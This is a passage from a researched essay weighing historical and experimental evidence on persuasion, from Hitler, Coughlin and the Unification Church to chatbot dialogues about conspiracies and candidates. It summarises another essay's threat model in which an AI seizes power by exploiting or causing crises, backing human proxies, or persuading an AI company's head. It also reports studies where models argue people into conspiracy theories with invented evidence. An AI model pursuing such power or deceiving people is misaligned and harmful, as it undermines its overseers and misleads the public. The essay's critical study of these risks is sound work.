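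The study also measures only what a speech added to the party's other campaigning. Local branches held their own meetings and put up posters, and other researchers studying Hesse and the 1930 election found that the Nazi vote grew more where the party held more events. They could not establish that the events caused the growth, because active branches tend to exist where support is already rising. Hitler's speeches may have kept these branches going by raising money and enthusiasm. Selb and Munzert found no systematic difference in later membership growth between places he visited and places he did not, but their samples were too small to detect a local rise straight after a speech.

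The stories that impress Alexander are mostly about people who devoted their lives to Hitler, and vote shares don't measure that devotion. If one listener in 500 became a full-time activist, the election results near the hall would barely change, but 4.5 million attendances would give the party about 9,000 activists, or fewer because many people went more than once. The study also starts in 1927, long after Hitler had won control of a tiny party in Munich. His influence over its members may have been extraordinary, but there is no comparison group to measure it against.

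### German radio before and after January 1933

Radio allows a better test of mass persuasion than rallies. A transmitter's signal weakens with distance and behind hills, so two similar towns can differ in how well they receive a station for reasons unrelated to their politics. Researchers can calculate the signal each town should have received and compare how the towns voted. This is a natural experiment in which geography roughly substitutes for random assignment.

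*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to German elections. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news that favoured it, and Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast for the Nazis, and radio access helped the party in the campaign for the 5 March election.

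The reversal is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because any differences in wealth or education between towns with good and bad reception could hardly explain a change within five weeks. The content of the broadcasts had changed, as had the government's power to keep its opponents off the air. The Nazis gained from radio once they had a near-monopoly of it, an advantage in distribution rather than eloquence.

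As the Nazi dictatorship established itself, radio helped the party enrol members and incited people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But even with the state behind the broadcasts, their effect depended on the listeners. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low.

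### Father Coughlin and the 1936 election

The best evidence that one famous speaker had a large effect concerns Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit whose weekly radio talks on politics and the economy attracted tens of millions of listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 presidential election but campaigned against him in 1936.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote. Coughlin's stations were not placed at random, and counties with a strong signal were often near large cities. Wang therefore used only the variation in signal strength caused by terrain. Two counties might be equally far from equally powerful transmitters, but a ridge might weaken the signal in one of them. Wang found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936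 vote by about 2 percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics, and it persisted after Coughlin left the air.

Wang tested this finding using Coughlin's turn against Roosevelt after the 1932 election. If counties with good reception had disliked Roosevelt all along, they should have voted against him in 1932 too. Comparing how Roosevelt's vote changed between 1932 and 1936 confirmed the result.

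Two points across a county may mean a much larger effect on the people who listened, but the persuasion rate is unknown, because signal strength does not reveal how many more people tuned in. Suppose the stronger signal added 10 listeners per 100 voters, and 60% of them would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. A loss of 2 votes per 100 then means that Coughlin turned away a third of the Roosevelt supporters he reached. If it added 25 listeners per 100 voters, the rate falls to 13%. Either figure would be far above the rates for late campaign contact in the previous section. (The listening figures here are invented to show the arithmetic.)

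Coughlin had advantages that a travelling speaker lacked. Listeners heard him at home every week for years, many regarded a priest as an authority, and his criticism of Roosevelt may have carried more weight because he had once supported him. The study measures the effect of this long relationship, whereas Selb and Munzert usually measured the effect of one extra visit, so the results do not show that Coughlin was a better speaker than Hitler. Coughlin's case is closer to a test of words alone because he reached most of his audience only by voice, although he needed a network of stations.

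Coughlin also overestimated his own influence, and the size of his audience was a very poor guide to how many people would vote as he asked. He promised to deliver nine million votes for a third-party candidate, William Lemke. Lemke received fewer than 900,000, and Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin apparently found it easier to weaken his listeners' support for a president than to move them to a candidate with no chance of winning.

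### Kate Smith's war bonds

On 21 September 1943 the singer Kate Smith spoke on the radio more than 60 times over about 18 hours, asking Americans to buy war bonds. Listeners pledged about $39 million. For *Mass Persuasion* (1946), the sociologist Robert Merton and his colleagues analysed her talks, interviewed 100 listeners at length and surveyed about 1,000 other people.

The interviews help explain why listeners responded. Many thought Smith was sincere, and they took her long day at the microphone as proof. She asked for sacrifice while plainly making one herself, so the length of the broadcast was part of the argument. Some people listened for hours and felt increasingly obliged to act. The same words would not have had this effect on a leaflet or from a speaker who could not get tired.

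No one can say how much of the $39 million Smith caused people to spend. The network carried her across the country on one day, so there was no comparable group that could not hear her. The broadcast also came during a national bond drive that sold nearly $19 billion, about 500 times as much. Some listeners had already meant to buy a bond, and she gave them a convenient moment and a telephone number. Others might have bought one at work the following week. A bond was also an investment that paid interest, so pledging $100 was a much smaller sacrifice than giving it away.

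Smith's effect was about $20 million if half the buyers would have bought anyway, and about $4 million if nine in ten would have. Either is a large amount for one day, but we cannot tell from the interviews which estimate is more accurate, because people are poor judges of what they would have done without a message.

### Success, circumstances and skill

People know about Hitler and other famous persuaders because they succeeded, and a list of the most successful leaders would contain extraordinary results even if luck had decided everything. Imagine 10,000 agitators of equal talent, each with one chance in 10,000 of taking over a country. On average one of them will succeed, and witnesses will later remember him as irresistible. Few people will write about the others. To learn how much talent mattered, a historian would need to compare Hitler with equally gifted speakers who failed, but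 nobody has a list of them.

Between the elections of May 1928 and September 1930, Germany's circumstances changed far more than Hitler's speaking did, because the Depression began. Selb and Munzert count 84 public speeches by Hitler in the 14 months before the 1928 election, when the Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote. He gave only 92 in the more than two years before the 1930 election, when the party's share rose to about 18%. The comparison is imperfect because Prussia, the largest German state, banned him from speaking in public until late 1928. But a speaker who could sway any crowd should have done better in 1928 in the places where he was free to speak.

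Many of the people these figures persuaded were also close to agreeing already. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar alarmed by Hitler's use of propaganda, surveyed voters in Ohio during the 1940 presidential campaign to learn whether campaigns could manipulate the public at will. As Selb and Munzert recount, he found that the campaign mostly activated leanings voters already had. Influence over a single person can have a similar explanation. Rasputin gained his hold over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, which gave him an opening he would have had with few other families.

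*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that circumstances matter but don't make success a matter of luck. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity, and he was ready to take it. The essay says an AI could also wait for a crisis, and could help cause one, as much of Lenin's advice to revolutionaries explained how to do. Lenin and Hitler both wrote down their plans years before they carried them out. The essay adds that a conscious, ruthless desire for power on this scale is rare in the general population but much less rare among dictators, which suggests that they gained power partly by trying.

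Many failures do not prove that success is luck. Nearly everyone who enters a chess tournament fails to win it, and the winner is still usually one of the best players. But chess players can show their skill by winning again under the same rules against new opponents, whereas very few people have built a mass movement twice in different countries or decades. Hitler did rebuild his party after a failed coup and a prison sentence, which is some evidence of ability, though he did it in the same country and with many of the same followers. The rarity of ruthless ambition shows that wanting power helps people get it, but not how many of those who want it succeed.

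The essay answers that an AI could back many human proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress. This would help if their chances were largely independent. If each of 100 proxies had a 1% chance, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. But proxies in the same country would depend on the same crisis and compete for the same followers. The friend whose view the essay disputes also expects other people to notice and resist, because societies adapt to new methods in a way software does not.

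Seizing an opportunity is a skill, then, but persuading people with words is only part of it. Hitler also needed organizers, money and street fighters, and he became chancellor without ever winning a majority, through a bargain with the conservative politicians around Hindenburg. That bargain could count as the most consequential kind of persuasion, because a handful of conversations made him chancellor after hundreds of speeches had failed to. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* likewise argues that an AI might need to win over only one well-placed person, such as the head of an AI company. Studies of voters provide little evidence about that danger. But Hindenburg's circle had its own reasons to make the deal, and we cannot tell from the historical record whether a less persuasive leader of the largest party in parliament would have got the same offer.

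## Recruitment to the Unification Church

Researchers compiled something close to a list of the people whom the Unification Church tried and failed to persuade, which nobody has for Hitler or L. Ron Hubbard. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in Korea, and his followers, whom outsiders called Moonies, believed he was the Messiah. Sociologists call it a new religious movement, while newspapers usually call such groups cults. In *Living the Divine Principle*, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (1978) described the commitment that outsiders found hard to understand. Members gave up careers and possessions, sold flowers or literature on the street for sixteen or more hours a day without pay, and married partners whom the church chose for them, sometimes within days of meeting. People who believe that talk can transform someone's life often cite groups like this one.

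### From the street to full-time membership

Recruitment usually began in the street, where members handed out leaflets and talked to passers-by, most of them young. They invited anyone interested to spend an evening at a local centre, then tried to persuade visitors to attend a weekend workshop with lectures on the movement's scripture, the *Divine Principle*. Guests who wanted more went on to longer workshops. A few then became full-time members, usually living in one of the church's centres.

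The weekend was an intense residential seminar. Barker's *In God's Name* describes it as cut off from the outside world, with guests rarely able to talk among themselves without a member present and likely to be accompanied even to the bathroom. Members also flattered their guests. The Spectator (1984) quotes Barker recalling that members in San Francisco gave her a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

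### The brainwashing charge

In the 1950s, "brainwashing" meant the methods that Chinese and Korean communists used to get false confessions from prisoners of war. They starved the prisoners, kept them awake, threatened them with death and often tortured them. Iannaccone (2006) recounts in *The Market for Martyrs* that the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied the word to the Unification Church in the 1970s. Popular books and news reports claimed that the church kidnapped young people, deprived them of sleep, filled them with sugar and overwhelmed their judgment with lectures, chanting and "love bombing". Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the church.

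In *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements*, Richardson describes a "second generation" of brainwashing theories, in which affection and guilt replace physical force and supposedly work better. But Edgar Schein, an expert on the Chinese programme for prisoners, which did use force, considered it a relative failure for the effort involved, according to a legal article quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*.

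Barker reports in *Religious Movements* (1986) that supporters of the brainwashing theory tended to be psychologists or psychiatrists, while most sociologists rejected it. Supporters had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Deprogrammed members condemned the movements much more than those who had left unaided. By the mid-1980s, two American scholarly societies had agreed to sign a court brief against the theory.

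### What happened to 1,000 guests

Barker gained access to the Unification Church because a member complained that academics knew the church only through the press and a disaffected former member. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that she stayed in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and that her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, records that her questionnaires covered 224 members, 217 workshop attenders and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

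For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, whereas all of them should have if the workshop was irresistible. According to Barker's later handbook, quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, 8% joined for more than a week and fewer than 4% were still members in 1981. The Spectator's review gives the first figure as 10%, which does not affect the argument.

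So of 1,000 guests, about 100 joined, about 80 stayed more than a week, and fewer than 40 were members two years later. Barker says those who left did so of their own accord. The retention figures also count against a later version of the brainwashing theory, which holds that such techniques retain members rather than recruit them. Barker's finding that most of the first large group of children born into the movement had left it by adulthood counts against this version too.

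The share of people who joined can vary widely depending on where the count starts. Iannaccone reports that fewer than one in 200 people who visited a centre at least once were still in the movement two years later. If 40 guests in 1,000 remained, and nearly all of them had come through a centre, the centres must have had more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 guests. According to Barker's handbook, at most one in 1,000 people who had visited in 1979 was a member by the mid-1980s.

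Nobody seems to have counted the people whom members stopped in the street. The top row of the table is therefore based on the illustrative assumption that one in 20 of them visited a centre.

| Starting point | People | Share still members after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Approached in the street (assumed) | 160,000 | 0.025% |
| Visited a centre | 8,000 | 0.5% |
| Attended a weekend workshop | 1,000 | 4% |
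| Joined | 100 | 40% |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 | 50% |

All the percentages are upper limits, given the assumption about street contacts. If only one passer-by in 100 visited a centre, the figure in the top row would fall to 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The percentages are higher in the later rows largely because uninterested people had already dropped out. The 4% is the rate among people who had agreed to give up a weekend, so a persuader who sends messages to strangers should expect a rate closer to the one for street contacts.

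The psychiatrist Marc Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, found similar rates in the United States. He gave people psychological tests at several points during a 21-day series of workshops. After the opening two-day workshop, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Barker gives Galanter's sample as 104 people, so about 30 continued and about nine joined.

Both researchers compared members with similar people outside the church, but neither randomly assigned people to attend a workshop. This matters less here than in studies of voting, because hardly anyone would have become a Unificationist without meeting the church. The share who joined is therefore close to a persuasion rate for the whole process. Guests also met the members and saw how they lived, so that rate can't be attributed to the lectures alone.

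Barker worked with the church's cooperation, and the church had reason to welcome low recruitment figures because it was accused of irresistible mind control. Her opponents called her an apologist for cults. However, the church's small size supports her count. The New York Review of Books reported that it claimed 7,000 "hardcore members" in the United States, and Iannaccone says the true number of full-time members never exceeded a few thousand. Barker put British membership at around 300 in 1978, with about a third of them overseas. Steven Hassan, a former member and leading advocate of the mind control theory, recalled a target of one new recruit per member per month. If 300 members and all their recruits had met that target for a year and nobody had left, the church would have had more than 1.2 million members.

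A better objection is that the church seems to have recruited more effectively at its camp at Boonville in California, where its methods were more systematic. Critics of the church concentrated on that camp. The London rate doesn't measure how well the most intense version of the method worked.

Barker's test also refutes only the strongest form of the charge, because a workshop that most guests resisted might still have manipulated the rest. She doubted that either total control by the group or a wholly free choice explained why people joined, and she looked for the combination of person and setting that did.

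### A low average and an extreme tail

The figures seem to support doubts that words can control people. The guests had volunteered, and they spent a weekend surrounded by people who wanted to convert them, with almost no chance to compare doubts in private. Yet more than 96% of them were not members two years later. Someone who could only send text would have much less control over the setting, so it is hard to believe that they could convert most of their readers.

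But the people who did join changed almost everything about their lives. As far as researchers could tell, no leaflet or advertisement in the campaign studies had nearly as large an effect on anyone. The upper limit on persuasion seems to be very high for someone susceptible enough.

Both conclusions can be true, because the average measures how much a persuader can expect to change a typical member of a group, not how far he can move the few people who respond most (the upper tail). If 35 guests in 1,000 change their lives completely and nobody else changes at all, those 35 would be hard to see in the average, as would a rare dangerous act.

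Which number matters depends on whether the persuader needs a particular person. He has a poor chance of persuading one chosen target, such as the engineer who holds a password, if he knows nothing special about her. But if anyone will do, he can approach 160,000 people and keep the 40 who respond. The church recruited this way, and much of its success came from finding susceptible people rather than overcoming ordinary people's resistance.

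Researchers disagree about what made people susceptible. According to Barker, the likely British convert was in his early twenties, middle-class and fairly well educated, had believed in God at some point, and was already asking what his life was for. A successful advertising executive was very unlikely to join. Galanter and colleagues (1979), in *The "Moonies"*, surveyed 237 members, who scored lower on a scale of psychological well-being than a group matched for age and sex. The members also reported significantly more neurotic distress before their conversion than after it. Iannaccone, however, says that the typical convert to a new religious movement tested as psychologically normal. The survey is weak evidence against him, because it measured well-being only after people had joined and relied on their memory of earlier distress. Converts had a reason to remember their old lives as unhappy,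 and Barker notes that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time.

If converts were already searching, the church may have caused less of the change in them. Without the church, some might have joined a different commune or become missionaries for an ordinary church. The church caused nearly all of their belief in Moon, but perhaps only part of their willingness to give up a career for a cause.

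The effect could last for many years in those who stayed long enough to marry. In the *Survey of the Unification Church 1982 Marriages*, 240 of 294 people still considered themselves members years later. The survey came from within the movement and asked only whether people called themselves members. According to the survey, most were no longer missionaries. Many had therefore kept the belief and returned to something like an ordinary life.

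### How much of the effect came from words

Some evidence suggests that people joined the church more because of friendship than argument. Iannaccone describes how the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied the church in San Francisco in the 1960s, when it had about a dozen members there. The group's leader, Young Oon Kim, had begun in Oregon with lectures and press releases, and the group later tried radio spots and public meetings. None of this produced any converts. The first three converts were neighbours who had befriended Kim after she rented a room from one of them. Later converts were friends or relatives of members, or had become close friends with them. Many others were interested in the doctrine but never joined, and nearly all of them had strong ties to outsiders who disapproved.

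Father Coughlin's broadcasts seem to have cost Roosevelt votes across whole counties, yet radio brought the Unification Church no converts. Coughlin had a much larger audience, but he also asked for much less, since listeners could vote against a president without moving out of their homes or losing friends.

Galanter's results support the same conclusion. Guests who stayed after the opening workshop accepted more of the creed and felt closer to the group than those who left. But among those who stayed, the people who eventually joined believed no more and felt no closer to the group than those who dropped out later. The joiners did have weaker personal ties outside the group. This suggests that the teaching could bring people close to joining but was not enough to make them join. However, the comparison involves only about nine joiners and 20 late dropouts, so a moderate difference in belief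 could easily have gone undetected.

Friendship may not have been the cause in every case. Someone who likes a doctrine will spend more time with the people who teach it and probably grow fond of them. Lofland and Stark also kept too few records of people who spent time with the group but never joined, which makes their explanation hard to test. Barker thought social contact was often, but by no means always, more important than belief.

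A persuader limited to text can supply the doctrine, the praise and a great deal of attention, but he can't eat with a recruit, sing with her in a group, sit beside her all weekend or keep her away from her friends. He can urge her to stop seeing them, but she can end the conversation and call one of them. He also can't bring her into a house full of people who already live the way he wants her to, which may have been the church's most effective means of persuasion.

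Isolation and force mattered even more at Jonestown, the jungle settlement in Guyana where more than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in November 1978. Barker writes that the community had rehearsed the suicide several times. But she also writes that the killing began with babies, who had cyanide squirted down their throats, and that several people had been shot trying to escape.

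Barker met a few Unification Church members who had joined after reading the *Divine Principle* without ever attending a workshop, so a static text can persuade at least some people to join. Nobody knows how many people read the book and didn't join. Weeks of written conversation have produced other extreme effects.

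## AI conversations about conspiracy theories and candidates

Much shorter written conversations can also change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported that conversations with a chatbot, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. Psychologists had long regarded these beliefs as nearly immune to evidence, because they thought people held them to satisfy needs such as certainty or belonging to a group.

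### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

In two online experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each description into a short statement. Participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), and the researchers kept only those who gave at least 50, the point marked "uncertain". They randomly assigned each person to a three-round conversation in which the model either argued against the theory or discussed an unrelated subject. The researchers gave the model each participant's reasons at the start and instructed it to "very effectively persuade". Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After the conversation, they rated the same statement again.

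In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. After the conversation, 27.4% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. That is a persuasion rate of about 26%, though moving a slider is much easier than changing a vote. The difference between groups was 12.3 points in the second experiment and 11.0 in a smaller test on less attentive survey-takers.

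In the first experiment, the effect had not measurably faded after 10 days or two months. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. The conversations also slightly lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned.

In 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of the 2,190 originally reported, and the average reduction is still about 20%. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

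Replication with new participants is better evidence than a corrected spreadsheet. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team has also repeated the experiment several times.

### Why the conversations worked

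The results of the first experiments had several possible explanations. Participants might have deferred to a machine they considered neutral, warmed to a patient listener or given in to long messages. The order of the questions might also have exaggerated the change. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these possibilities on 1,290 new participants by changing one feature of the procedure at a time.

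| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement leaves out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
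| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it might easily have missed a feature worth 3 points. The last version also removed several things at once. The model still said the theory was false, but instead of citing sources and specific facts, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of the September 11 attacks.

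A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether persuasion required a conversation. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject. A single message, which the model wrote to answer the participant's stated reasons, lowered it by 11.8. After adjustment for the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

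In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but belief still fell by about 11 points among those with low trust.

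These results suggest that the model persuaded people mainly by supplying relevant facts. Few people can explain, without preparation, both how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became and why the flag on the moon seemed to wave. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, the model's advantage comes more from how few people have that evidence at hand than from any new persuasive power in its words.

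### Arguing people into one

Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims in the 2024 study as true and none as false. This could have been reassuring, since it suggested that only true claims might persuade so strongly and that someone using the same model to lie would fail.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against it. The model's instructions allowed it to lie, except where noted in the table. The figures are average changes in belief, in points.

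| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could lie, neither arguing for conspiracy theories nor arguing against them had a consistent advantage. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

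So false claims can also persuade this strongly, at least for people who start out undecided. Readers respond to what looks like evidence, and they can't check it in the middle of a conversation. But the experiments included no firm sceptics, so they don't show that a chatbot could make someone who is sure the moon landings happened believe they were faked. They also had no control group, because earlier control conversations had produced almost no change.

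Lies were not essential to persuasion either. In the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points. A model can mislead with true statements by omitting context or by placing them together so that they suggest a false conclusion. Among the newer models, 41% of Claude's claims supporting conspiracy theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude's average effect was at least as large.

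Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes started presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. This is a limit on what GPT-5.2 would say, and it would not apply to a model that argued for the theory as instructed.

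Truth did have some advantages. In the first of the four experiments, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After corrections, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, where participants also wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance.

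The researchers take the gap between beliefs and posts as a sign that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since that pressure should have affected both. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone might move a slider to oblige a researcher and still be unwilling to put their name to a strange claim.

### Conversations about candidates

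Voters often have stronger reasons to resist persuasion about a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds.

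In the United States, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model supporting Trump had a smaller effect on Harris's supporters. In Canada and Poland, the models moved the other side's supporters by about 10 points. The effect on support for the Massachusetts measure was also large. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the persuasion was still measurable more than a month later.

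The change in views of candidates was much less durable than the change in conspiracy beliefs, possibly because of what participants heard afterwards. Supporters of a candidate go back to friends, news and advertisements that repeat the case for their side, while hardly anyone campaigns to restore a person's belief in a particular conspiracy theory.

Factual claims also mattered in the Canadian and Polish experiments, where the model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use them. The next section covers whether making more claims persuades people more.

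The American result is about five times the average effect of the 2020 presidential advertisements that Swayable tested, and far above the near-zero effect of late campaign contact on votes. The advertisement tests are the fairer comparison because they also measured effects on attentive people immediately afterwards. However, their average covers all viewers, while the 4-point American result covers only the opponent's supporters. Canvassers and direct mail face a harder task because voters can close the door or throw the leaflet away, whereas participants paid to finish a survey read to the end. If two-thirds of the effect disappears within a month or so, an initial gain of 4 points shrinks to little more than 1, even among people who had the whole conversation.

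Nature Asia (2025) similarly cautions that the effect in a real campaign is unclear because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Knowing this could make people more guarded, but telling participants about the AI's aim made little difference in the conspiracy experiments. The larger uncertainty is whether voters would choose to have such a conversation.

In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that such models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. David Rand, a co-author of the candidate study, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In the conspiracy experiments, lies had no consistent advantage, which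 supports Rand's claim, but they had no consistent disadvantage either.

### Why the size of the effect depends on the subject

The same method moved some beliefs by 4 points and others by more than 20, so nobody can estimate a general limit from one topic. Part of the variation probably comes from how much people already know. Suppose someone thinks a theory is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. If she learns a fact that would be twice as likely if the theory were false, her odds should halve to 2 to 1, or 67%, a drop of 13 points. If she had already taken that fact into account, hearing it again should not change her belief.

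This would explain why Americans moved less than Canadians and Poles. Trump had run for president twice and served a term, and most voters had heard the case for and against him many times. In Canada, Mark Carney had entered electoral politics only months before the vote, and Karol Nawrocki in Poland had never held elected office. But the countries also differ in party systems and in how much voters dislike the other side, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

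A more direct test did not support the explanation. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, participants who said they had heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. The measure was crude, because people may have heard a dozen objections without hearing an answer to the reason that convinced them. Participants who thought the objections they had heard were weak did change their beliefs less. Future experiments could ask people whether they already knew the particular facts the model used.

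The same arithmetic implies that people who are nearly certain should hardly move, since halving the odds for someone at 98% leaves her at 96%. Yet the most confident fifth of participants moved substantially, which suggests that many people who rate their confidence near 100 have not considered the evidence closely enough to be that sure.

Party and identity reduced the effect less than theories of motivated reasoning would predict. In the 2024 experiments, the conversations lowered belief that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points, close to the effect on other theories. For participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports reductions in beliefs deeply tied to religious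 and ethnic prejudice. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting effect on another view closely linked to party.

These are all beliefs about what happened, but a choice of candidate also depends on what a voter wants, which facts may not change. A voter can accept that her candidate broke a promise and still vote for him because she wants lower taxes or fears the other party. Party can also affect whether people trust the persuader. In an experiment on economic misconceptions reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

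Persuasion also depends on the evidence available to cite. The instruction to be accurate made arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive but left arguments against them about as persuasive as before, presumably because the accurate evidence mostly contradicted the theories. The effect also varied by topic. Across the four experiments, belief that the September 11 attacks were an inside job differed by 39 points between people who heard a case for the theory and people who heard a case against it. The gap was only 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a secret American air base, perhaps because a model has less to cite about a place whose work is secret.

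Researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories about recent events. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes their two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments began within days of the first event and shortly after the second, when even investigators knew little. The chatbot questioned people's reasoning and admitted when there was too little information to reach a conclusion. It still reduced belief, so a persuader can make some progress by showing that a person's evidence is weak, even with few facts to offer instead.

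## Larger models, special training and prompts: the search for stronger AI persuasion

If AI systems persuade people mainly by supplying facts, a model that knows more and writes better should persuade them more. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger, so researchers tested whether bigger models were more persuasive. The first large experiment suggested that increasing size would soon stop making models more persuasive. A year later, a second study found several other ways to increase their persuasiveness.

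### An apparent ceiling for single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared political arguments written by 24 language models. Each model wrote three arguments of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. The researchers measured a model's size by its number of parameters, the values set during training. The smallest model had 70 million. The developers of the two largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had not published a figure, so the researchers assumed 300 billion. They gave the other 22 models, which anyone can download and modify, the same brief training in following instructions so that these models would differ mainly in size.

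In spring 2024, 25,982 Americans read one of these 720 messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A model of average size (38 billion parameters) moved readers by 5.8 points. No model did significantly better than the human messages, which earlier research had found persuasive.

Persuasion rose with the natural logarithm of a model's size, by 1.26 points per unit (interval 0.65 to 1.87). On a logarithmic curve, each multiplication by the same number adds the same amount. A tenfold increase in size raises the natural logarithm by about 2.3, so the predicted gain is

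$$1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 1.26 \times 2.30 \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

A model with 70 billion parameters should therefore be 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, and a model with 700 billion should gain another 2.9. But the first step takes 63 billion extra parameters and the second takes 630 billion. Each extra parameter adds less than the one before, though the curve has no upper limit.

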